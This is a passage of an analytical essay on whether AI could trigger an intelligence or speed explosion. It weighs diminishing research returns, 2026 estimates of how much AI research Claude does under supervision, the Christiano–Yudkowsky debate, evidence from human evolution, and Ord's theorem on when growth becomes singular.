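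He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and the rest take longer and longer, like catching fish in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

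These figures show how the results of a given amount of research effort change. Thorstad is right that better researchers don't replenish the supply of easy discoveries. But they can keep up the rate of discovery for a time, and in a self-improvement loop every generation of researchers would be better than the last. Chip makers made up for the falling productivity of their research by spending far more money and hiring far more people, while the loop would have to do so with better machines.

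*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this contest as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of new discoveries rises when existing technology improves by 1% and all outside inputs stay constant. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates by itself. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, the growth rate falls. Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below 1, which supports Thorstad.

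But AI research has an additional loop, because better algorithms make more capable AI systems, which help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the two products. If the loop through the stock of existing ideas contributes 0.4, the loop through AI has to contribute more than 0.6 for growth to accelerate.

Progress can continue with an elasticity below 1. Suppose design ability starts at 100, the first gain is 10, and each gain is proportional to the square root of the current level, which is an elasticity of one half. After ten generations, design ability reaches 222, compared with 259 under proportional growth. After 100 generations, it is about 35 times its starting level, while proportional growth would have multiplied it by almost 14,000. So machines could still go far beyond human designers if proportionality failed, though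 more slowly than believers in an explosion expect. Returns would have to fall much faster than this to produce the series that levels off at 21%.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation became infinitely fast and the other tenth stayed the same, the whole would run only ten times as fast. His fourth is that physical limits eventually hinder improvement, as they have for transistors. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

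Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had risen in step with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 to 114 billion.

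This last argument is weaker than it looks, because some of these performance measures are logarithmic. In the Elo ratings for chess and Go, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially. The comparison with hardware also leaves out how much better a machine becomes at designing other machines, which is what matters most to Chalmers.

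Chalmers's 2012 reply predates Thorstad's paper but addresses similar doubts, raised by McDermott, about whether machines could go much further than people. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument. He repeats that evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting what computation can do. He adds that even if machines could not run better algorithms than people do, great speed and numbers could have nearly the same effect as superintelligence.

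That reply gives good reason to think there is plenty of room above human intelligence. But it does little to show that each step up makes the next one as easy, which is the claim Thorstad disputes. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thought an explosion was more likely to fail because people or machines chose not to pursue it.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

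Until recently, AI systems did too little AI research for anyone to test any of this on them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

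Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, which means that it does large parts of a task under close direction. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had also said in June that the company had not yet reached "recursive self-improvement", its term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help.

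The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. If the tasks Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks. But other stages of the work can limit the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude produced code so fast that human review became the constraint.

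Staff surveys are a more direct but less reliable source. In April 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that their labour was really accelerated about 1.55 times. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, refers to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

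Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and follow an improvement round the loop in three steps:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, so 10% more effort eventually brings about 10% more efficient algorithms.
2. Better algorithms raise the capability of models. A tripling in efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
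3. More capable models increase research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the size of this effect, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

They conclude that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this with the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, to the later Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers gained nothing from the first model and were four times as productive with the second, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach 15% per point, researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

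At 9% a point, a 10% improvement in algorithms would produce a further improvement of about 5.5%, then 3%, and so on, close to the shrinking series that Chalmers imagined. At Redwood Research's estimate of a little under 3% a point, the first 10% would produce less than 2%. AI could still progress quickly, because companies keep adding chips and staff from outside the loop. Burtsev makes the same distinction, noting that rapid progress is possible without self-amplification and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

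Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also concerns engineers' tasks, and research needs computing power as well as labour, so the effect on total research output should be smaller.

But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. They report that in a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but could be soon.

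Even then the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the remaining total by only 8%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

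Estimates for a single company could also miss amplification across the industry. In Burtsev's model, laboratories learn from one another's advances. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory is below the threshold on its own, but each unit of progress leads to 1.1 more across the two, so their combined progress amplifies itself.

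The loop also falls short of Good's conclusion because it requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, the ability to find better algorithms. Their model treats broad capability, which covers economically useful work in general, as a separate but correlated trait. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it at nearly the same rate, and a shortage of suitable training data could prevent that. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

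## What intelligence can do for speed and strength, and what it needs from them

Another argument for singling out intelligence is that people have used it to gain speed and strength, while cheetahs have no way to turn their speed into intelligence, nor elephants their strength. This argument does not depend on whether intelligence amplifies itself.

### From brains to cars and cranes

People have used their intelligence to build machines that are much faster and stronger than animals. A cheetah can reach about 100 km/h over a short distance, while Thrust SSC, a car with two jet engines, set a land speed record of 1,228 km/h in 1997. An elephant can lift a few hundred kilograms with its trunk, while in 2008 a crane at a Chinese shipyard lifted a barge weighing just over 20,000 tonnes, about as much as 4,000 elephants. The motorcycles that outran cheetahs in Maciej Cegłowski's Idle Words talk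 are a more modest example.

Natural selection has never produced an animal that runs on wheels. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses this example to illustrate how engineers differ from evolution. Freely rotating parts do exist in living things, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that makes the fuel used by cells. But a large animal could evolve wheels only through a series of intermediate forms that each helped it survive, and a partly formed wheel would not help. An engineer can picture the finished wheel, notice what would go wrong and correct the design before building anything.

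Speed can contribute to intelligence indirectly. A faster predator may catch more food, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so speed could help to feed a larger brain. But speed would only supply the energy, and natural selection would still have to produce the larger brain, which hasn't happened in cheetahs.

Money can buy speed or strength at least as easily as intelligence can produce them. A rich person with no gift for engineering can buy a crane, or hire someone to design a bigger one. But this works only where there are engineers to hire, so the money buys other people's intelligence.

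Using intelligence to increase speed and strength would not by itself cause a runaway, since those traits would only be correlated with intelligence. But it could help keep a runaway going, because a designer held up by a slow robot or a weak crane can design a better one.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on cheetahs

Humans were intelligent for a very long time before they could travel faster than a cheetah runs. In an online conversation in November 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about what this suggested about AI. Christiano expected AI to attract huge investment and speed up research for years before it was powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come suddenly, from a line of research that had looked unprofitable.

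Yudkowsky described intelligence as a product that brains make and called it G. G can be used to make other things, but it takes a large amount to outdo a specialist at making any of them. He then imagined an investor who wants fast animals and, unlike natural selection, has foresight and can copy whatever works. Ten thousand years ago, this investor would have put money into the muscles and tendons of cheetahs, and might have envied falcons. The investor would have ignored humans, who weren't the fastest runners and became worth copying only when the contest for speed was almost over.

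Christiano found the analogy confusing. He said humans are good at breeding animals, so the puzzle was why nobody used a little G to improve the selection of cheetahs, rather than why nobody used it to build a car. He mainly objected that Yudkowsky's story is about when an AI becomes a better robot, whereas Christiano cared about when AI replaces the people who design robots. Cheetah evolution has no equivalent of those designers.

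Yudkowsky replied that if AI could replace people at designing robots, it sounded to him as if the world "is about to end or has already ended". He had focused on AI as a better robot because he thought profitable robots were what would attract the investment Christiano expected. Christiano answered that AI would be mediocre at research before it was great at it, and that even mediocre AI would be spectacularly valuable, mainly for speeding up work on AI.

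Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that intelligence beats the cheetah only at a late stage, but disagreed about whether smaller amounts of it are useful for design before then. Events since then fit Christiano's view better. By 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the research work at a leading AI company, under human supervision, and the world had not ended. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claimed only that his scenario was possible.

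People spent thousands of years breeding horses for war, transport and racing, and the fastest sprinters reach about 88 km/h, still a little slower than a cheetah. Applying intelligence to muscles and tendons brought modest gains, and people made large ones only when they switched to engines, which required metalworking, fuel and considerable knowledge of physics.

Yudkowsky then pointed out that it is unwise to attack an elephant with your bare hands, which he took to show that brains are an advantage only once they can produce weapons. Christiano said that the elephant wins because of its body. He predicted that a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant without using tools, because humans are better at planning and controlling their movements. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint, though he conceded that the human might win after some practice. Neither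 cited evidence, and Christiano admitted that he didn't know much about the subject.

Christiano may have been right about the elephant, but he conceded that brains make us only slightly faster. A better brain can help an animal use its muscles more effectively, but the animal would need a machine to go twelve times as fast as a cheetah.

### The evidence from human evolution

If more intelligence is so useful, it matters how hard each increase is to get. The best-known evidence comes from the hominids, the species on the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the two species lies in how their brains work, because selection can change an organ's size quickly. If enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have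 done it much sooner.

Hominids became much more intelligent while their brains grew fourfold rather than a hundredfold. That still counts against any rule that steady gains in intelligence always take exponentially more computing power, as gains in performance did in the survey that Thorstad cited.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, selection would have favoured using the saved energy elsewhere in the body, and brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead they grew, so better ways of thinking seem to have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

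The timing of human evolution also suggests that successive gains in intelligence did not become sharply harder. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and then about 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If each step had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second period should have been much longer. Yudkowsky expects the objection that he has picked convenient fossils, and answers that brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires also suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

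But selection may have concentrated increasingly on brains as hominids competed more by outwitting one another. Progress could then have looked steady even though each improvement was harder to find. Yudkowsky replies with two standard formulas from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fractional advantage *s* in reproduction, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

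A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and doing so takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time more than two million years, which is longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. So the advantage each improvement gave its carriers can't have fallen very far, or evolution would almost have stopped.

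But these formulas measure advantage in offspring, which is only loosely linked to intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, someone who is only slightly cleverer than the competition may have many more children. A machine that is only slightly better at design gains no comparable advantage. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility, and also that brain size is weak evidence of how large the returns were. Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than we do, which suggests no strong recent selection for still larger ones.

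Yudkowsky takes the large gap between humans and other animals as further evidence that intelligence did not become much harder to improve at higher levels. If it had, other species should have had time to come close. Only humans have built a rocket, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species is so much more poisonous than its rivals that it has taken over.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees may exaggerate how much more intelligent each human is, because no individual could build a rocket alone. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language and writing let them build on one another's discoveries. If most of the human lead came from starting to accumulate knowledge, that gain can't be repeated. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have gained all they could from sharing knowledge. He points out that printing brought large benefits long after speech and writing, and suggests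 that machines might copy whole skills from one another. But he admits that it is hard to tell from records of past growth whether a gain could happen only once.

All of this concerns a single line of descent, our own. Nobody would be around to study a planet where intelligence never evolved, so hominid evolution is poor evidence of how likely intelligence is to appear. It can still show that no step in our own evolution required an enormous brain.

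The evolutionary record also stops at modern humans. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for increasing intelligence to become much harder just above the human level. Like Chalmers, he expects engineers to find it easier than natural selection did. That is a reasonable default, but it is an extrapolation. No hominid ever redesigned its own brain, so human evolution can't show how much one gain in design ability would help produce the next.

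### Tools, culture and bodies

If shared knowledge explains much of the human lead, cars and cranes exist partly because of things outside anyone's head. Vinding separates cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could then improve them, but he notes that most machines for producing and using energy already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice more.

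Thrust SSC beat the cheetah by burning a great deal of fuel, not by being more efficient. Vinding allows that people could build more machines and power stations, but points out that the existing machines and the available energy would limit how fast they could do so.

Vinding therefore thinks that the whole economy does the improving, so asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who used the chip maker Intel as an example. Intel's chips go into the computers that help design its next chips, and those computers do calculations that no human could. This feedback loop already has superhuman parts, but Naam wrote in 2010 that Intel's percentage growth had slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents were working on software, they would soon be waiting for hardware and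 energy.

The designers themselves don't improve in the Intel loop or in Thorstad's figures on research productivity, so Intel's slowing growth is weak evidence about a loop in which they do. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the history of technology. Agriculture, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up its neurons.

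François Chollet went further than Vinding and argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky's reply (MIRI, 2017) quotes his essay passage by passage. Chollet held that intelligence depends on its situation, including body, upbringing and culture. He doubted that a newly made human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. He concluded that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".

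Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience of the world, but denied that it needs a lot. Human players had built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero passed them after three days of playing against itself. He also thought that people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes. The example of children raised in the wild doesn't show that nobody could design a mind that develops without other people. Nearly all our ancestors grew up among other people, so natural selection never favoured brains that could develop without them.

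Yudkowsky also argued that Chollet's reasoning would apply to animals. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. This is a good reply to the view that such dependence keeps all minds at about the same level. Chollet could answer that humans pulled ahead largely by developing a culture, which is the factor he was stressing. The Go example also favours Yudkowsky, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. A program that designs medicines can't test them by playing against itself.

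In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence is rooted in constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and movement, so a closed system could not develop into a superintelligence. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain. His objection applies most strongly to a program with no outside connections, and less to one that can read the internet, direct robots and ask a laboratory to run a test. Yudkowsky, for instance, pictures a fast AI as a high-speed human civilisation in a box with slow internet access.

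### When thinking takes half the time

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on thinking and 50 on building and testing. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take 50 days, so it would go only twice as fast. The table shows what could happen after that.

| Change to the project | Thinking (days) | Building and testing (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
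| Thinking is instantaneous | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Thinking is instantaneous and physical work goes twice as fast | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Thinking is instantaneous and better plans remove four-fifths of the physical work | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the original project, doubling the speed of the physical work would have cut the total time by only a quarter, but once thinking takes no time, it cuts the total in half. Yudkowsky expects a sensible agent to invest in whatever is slowing it down, such as slow robots or instruments. But he accepts that new equipment takes longer to build than a program takes to rewrite, so physical work could limit the speed of progress for a while.

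The last row depends on thinking better as well as faster. An engineer who understands a material well may need two prototypes where someone else would need ten. How much better thinking can reduce the number of trials varies by field, as does the amount of waiting.

Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory shuts at night. If it shuts so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking probably limits its progress more than its equipment does. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on a space telescope, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. Mathematicians barely have to wait for equipment. The test is imperfect because some experiments keep running after everyone has gone home.

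In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, and that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up research at most fivefold. These guesses don't fit a project that spends fixed shares of its time on thinking and computing, because a 50-fold gain from faster thinking would require thinking to take up about 98% of the time, and a fivefold gain from faster processors would require computing to take up about 80%. But Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to run smaller experiments that finished sooner. A calculation with fixed shares leaves out such changes, so it may underestimate what faster thinking can do.

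Much of this dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that intelligence is needed, that it is sufficient, and that it is in shortest supply. Thrust SSC needed designers, but it needed metal and fuel just as much, so being needed doesn't set intelligence apart. Vinding, Chollet and Heylighen are right that intelligence isn't sufficient either. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines in the fifteenth century, but he had no engine that could have powered one.

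None of that shows which factor is in shortest supply, and the speedup from greater intelligence depends on which one is. Where skilled designers are scarce and materials are easy to buy, better design brings large gains even though it can't replace the materials. But an intelligence explosion would make design ability plentiful, so further progress would increasingly depend on things like how fast a robot can assemble a chip factory and how much a crane can lift.

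## Faster processing without greater intelligence

Processing speed is the number of calculations a computer does in a second. It might drive its own growth, because a machine that designed processors would finish the work sooner if its own processor were faster. A cheetah's running speed can't drive its own growth, because running faster doesn't help anyone design a faster runner.

### The speed explosion

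Chalmers quotes a short version of the argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996, when computers had been getting about twice as fast every two years. Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling takes the designers two years of work. Once AI systems as capable as human engineers do the designing, the first doubling takes them two years. They then move to the new processors and think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. Later doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on.

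Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because each one uses half of the time that remains (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Speed therefore passes every finite level within four years, which makes this singular growth, even though none of the machines has to be more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers traces the idea to the 1980s, but the original loop was slightly different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined computing power getting cheaper, so that a fixed budget buys more and more machine scientists, who make computing power cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

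- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines. Solomonoff set A to about 0.173 so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

With any positive budget, the community in this model becomes infinitely large at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21 and a half years with a hundredth. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling costs offset most of the cut.

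Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high" but still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He recognized that the equations were most likely to fail if computing stopped getting cheaper. It had kept getting cheaper only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. Yudkowsky's 1996 article predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later marked it obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

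At the rate seen in chips, falling research productivity would slow the speed explosion only modestly. On Thorstad's figures, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. If chips doubled in speed every two years, each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. Including this increase in Yudkowsky's series lengthens the total from 4 years to about 4.7, because the designers still double in speed each time. The total would become infinite only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last. The assumption that all the work speeds up is harder to defend, since faster thinking doesn't get a chip factory built any sooner.

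### Are speed and intelligence independent?

Chalmers says the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. He also describes a combined case, in which each machine, within two years of its own working time, designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The table compares this case with each explosion on its own, again giving each machine two years of working time.

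| What improves in each generation | Time for ten generations | Final speed | Final intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles | Just under 4 years | 1,024 times the start | Unchanged |
| Intelligence rises by 10% | 20 years | Unchanged | 2.6 times the start |
| Both | Just under 4 years | 1,024 times the start | 2.6 times the start |

The first row supports Chalmers's claim, since speed grows enormously while intelligence stays the same. But the process needs some intelligence at the start. Yudkowsky's series begins only when AI systems match human engineers, and a pocket calculator running a billion times as fast still couldn't design anything. Processing speed amplifies itself only in a system that can already design processors, much as precise tools lead to more precise ones only when someone supplies the methods.

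Intelligence needs speed too, since a brilliant designer who took a million years over each thought would be useless. But a slow designer who understands processors can, given time, design a faster one and so become faster itself, whereas a fast machine that can't design can't use its speed to acquire that ability unless it already has some way of learning or searching for it.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) raises a doubt about the second row. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a society of AI systems with a fixed amount of computing power, even if its members keep improving their algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and researchers have since found much more efficient algorithms year after year. But they were also getting more computing power for their experiments, so their progress doesn't cleanly test what happens when computing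 power stays fixed.

### The fast-thinking dog

People who expect an intelligence explosion often point out that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. Walsh replied, adapting an example from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He accepted that faster computers had helped AI programs learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of training and experience, and he doubted that a machine could skip those just by running faster. A machine wouldn't need to skip them if it could practise inside a computer, as AlphaGo Zero did, because running faster would also shorten its training.

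In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that nobody has done the experiment. He argued that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, since people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours. He anticipated the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures. Some people missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities, and others recover from serious brain damage, which suggested to him that brain tissue is fairly general-purpose. He also compared the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran fast enough.

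The comparison with the 286 supports the case for a sped-up dog less than it appears to. A faster 286 could recognise speech because somebody had written a speech-recognition program for it. The extra speed would let the program finish in time, but it wouldn't supply the program. The medical cases have a similar weakness, because they involve people whose brains grew under human genes and learned among other humans. They show how adaptable a human brain is, not what a dog's brain could become.

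Yampolskiy is right that the dog example rests on intuition and that only an experiment, perhaps on an accurate simulation of a dog, could settle it. He also notes that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. That is true, but the higher score would mostly reflect the time limit. A person who now solves in one minute what used to take ten is no better at problems they couldn't solve in a year.

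In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked an internet mailing list whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. He pointed out that an ordinary person with enough paper, time and patience could act as a universal Turing machine, carrying out any computer program by hand, one step at a time. Yudkowsky (1997) answered that it depends on the definition of intelligence. The brain would become superintelligent if intelligence meant the number of calculations per second, but not if it meant being smarter.

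The programmer Hal Finney (1997) thought that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they worked. He proposed testing this by giving an average person hard problems from the Mensa entrance tests and as much time as they liked.

Bostrom's point about Turing machines is that a person who carried out a superintelligent program by hand, billions of times faster than normal, would produce superintelligent answers without understanding them. A dog couldn't follow the instructions at any speed. The person would still need the program, though, and would have to find it themselves if nobody had written it.

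A person who thought faster but no more intelligently could try every possibility. If a design involved 100 yes-or-no choices, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and testing a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years. Doubling the speed would let the person search only one more choice in the same time. An engineer who saw that 70 of the choices made no difference would have only about a billion combinations left, and could test them at the original speed in a billionth of a second. So speed can replace insight when the possibilities are few and good answers are easy to recognise, but in a large enough search a little insight helps more than an enormous increase in speed.

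Walsh's dog example therefore counts against the view that speed alone can turn a poor thinker into a good one. It does not refute the speed explosion, which starts with machines that can already do an engineer's job and only makes them much faster. Yampolskiy's reply shows that a slow version of a good method may only need more speed, but it gives no reason to think that speed will produce the method. Neither argument settles Finney's question of how far ordinary human thinking could get with unlimited time.

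### What a speed-up looks like from inside and outside

Hutter explored the difference between speed and intelligence by asking who would notice a speed explosion. He imagined intelligent programs living in a virtual world inside a computer while ordinary people watch from outside.

First, suppose the computer running the virtual world gets faster, and everything in that world speeds up equally. The inhabitants notice no change, because their clocks and surroundings have sped up as much as their thoughts. If they can see the real world, it seems to slow down, but the people in it seem no less intelligent. If the computer's speed becomes infinite at a finite date, the inhabitants live through an endless future before that date, and the real world appears to stop.

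People outside the virtual world can at first record its events and play them back in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only rough statistics, as if they were studying a gas. Hutter adds that the inhabitants would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. The observers would know that something was speeding up, but could not tell whether it was becoming more intelligent.

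So neither group would observe an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks in what sense one has happened. When everything speeds up equally, it seems fairly clear that none has, because every inhabitant makes the same decisions as before, only sooner. This is a good illustration of Chalmers's claim that speed can explode by itself. The outsiders' confusion is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, since people can fail to recognise one.

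Hutter then considered speeding up the thinkers and their surroundings separately. If only the thinker gets faster, it has more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions, but it waits longer, by its own clock, for new information. If only the surroundings get faster, it receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. He expects the benefit to level off in both cases, because extra thought about limited information eventually stops helping, and a thinker with limited computing power can absorb only so much information. A machine that designs processors is like the thinker that speeds up alone, because factories and experiments stay at their old pace.

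Hutter thought speed and intelligence can be hard to separate. When two programs always give the same answers, he doubted that the faster one is more intelligent. But some programs give better answers with more computing power. A chess program, for example, can look more moves ahead on a faster computer, so someone who sees only its moves would judge it a better player. Other programs soon stop improving, however much power they get.

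Hutter identifies a true increase in intelligence using the definition he published with Shane Legg in 2007, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system's score, from 0 to 1, is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI, a theoretical system that always makes the best possible decision given the information it has, has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but real systems can come closer to it.

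On this definition intelligence has an upper limit, which Hutter illustrates with games. In a world where people did nothing but play noughts and crosses, everyone could learn to play perfectly, and after that faster computers would make nobody more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much computation that players can only approach it. Changing the scale, for example by replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I), could make the maximum score infinite, but the players would be no better.

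Hutter therefore doubts that "explosion" will be the right word, though he doesn't rule it out. In a fiercely competitive society of systems close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which ones survive, as split seconds decide a race. An intelligence explosion might eventually lead to such a society. Hutter thinks humans are probably far below the limit of intelligence, and he notes that we are more intelligent than dogs without being faster than they are. If he is right on both points, intelligence could still rise a great deal, but faster processing would not be evidence that it had risen.

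### Ord's theorem

Yudkowsky's series becomes infinite after four years because each generation takes half as long as the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord proved a theorem that shows how much depends on this shortening. It applies to any loop that improves a system in separate steps, whether they increase its speed, intelligence or another capability.

Suppose the first generation takes time T₁ and raises the capability by some finite amount, the second takes T₂, and so on. The proof takes three steps:

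1. Finitely many finite gains can't make the capability infinite, so singular growth requires infinitely many generations before some fixed date. That is possible only if T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
2. If infinitely many generations do fit in but their gains add up to a finite total, the capability never rises above that total plus its starting level. So the gains must add up to infinity.
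3. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, the capability passes every finite level before the total time is up.

Growth is therefore singular exactly when both conditions hold. Ord calls the condition on the times the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone can complete infinitely many steps. The table applies the theorem to some simple series.

| Length of each generation (months) | Total time | Gain in each generation | Total gain | Singular? |
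|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 12, 6, 3 … | 48 months | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Unlimited | Yes |
| 24, 6, 2⅔, 1½ … | About 39 months | 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Unlimited | Yes |
| 24, 12, 6, 3 … | 48 months | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | 2 | No |
| 24, 12, 8, 6 … | Unlimited | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | Unlimited | No |
| 24, 24, 24, 24 … | Unlimited | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | Unlimited | No |

The gains don't have to grow. They stay the same in the first row and shrink in the second, where it takes more than 12,000 generations for them to add up to 10. But the generations do have to get shorter quickly enough. In the second row the *n*th generation takes 24/*n*² months, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had already found to be fast enough in his own version of the speed explosion. In the fourth row it takes 24/*n* months, which is slightly too slow. The gain doubles each time in that row, but no gain is large enough to make up for generations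 that shrink too slowly.

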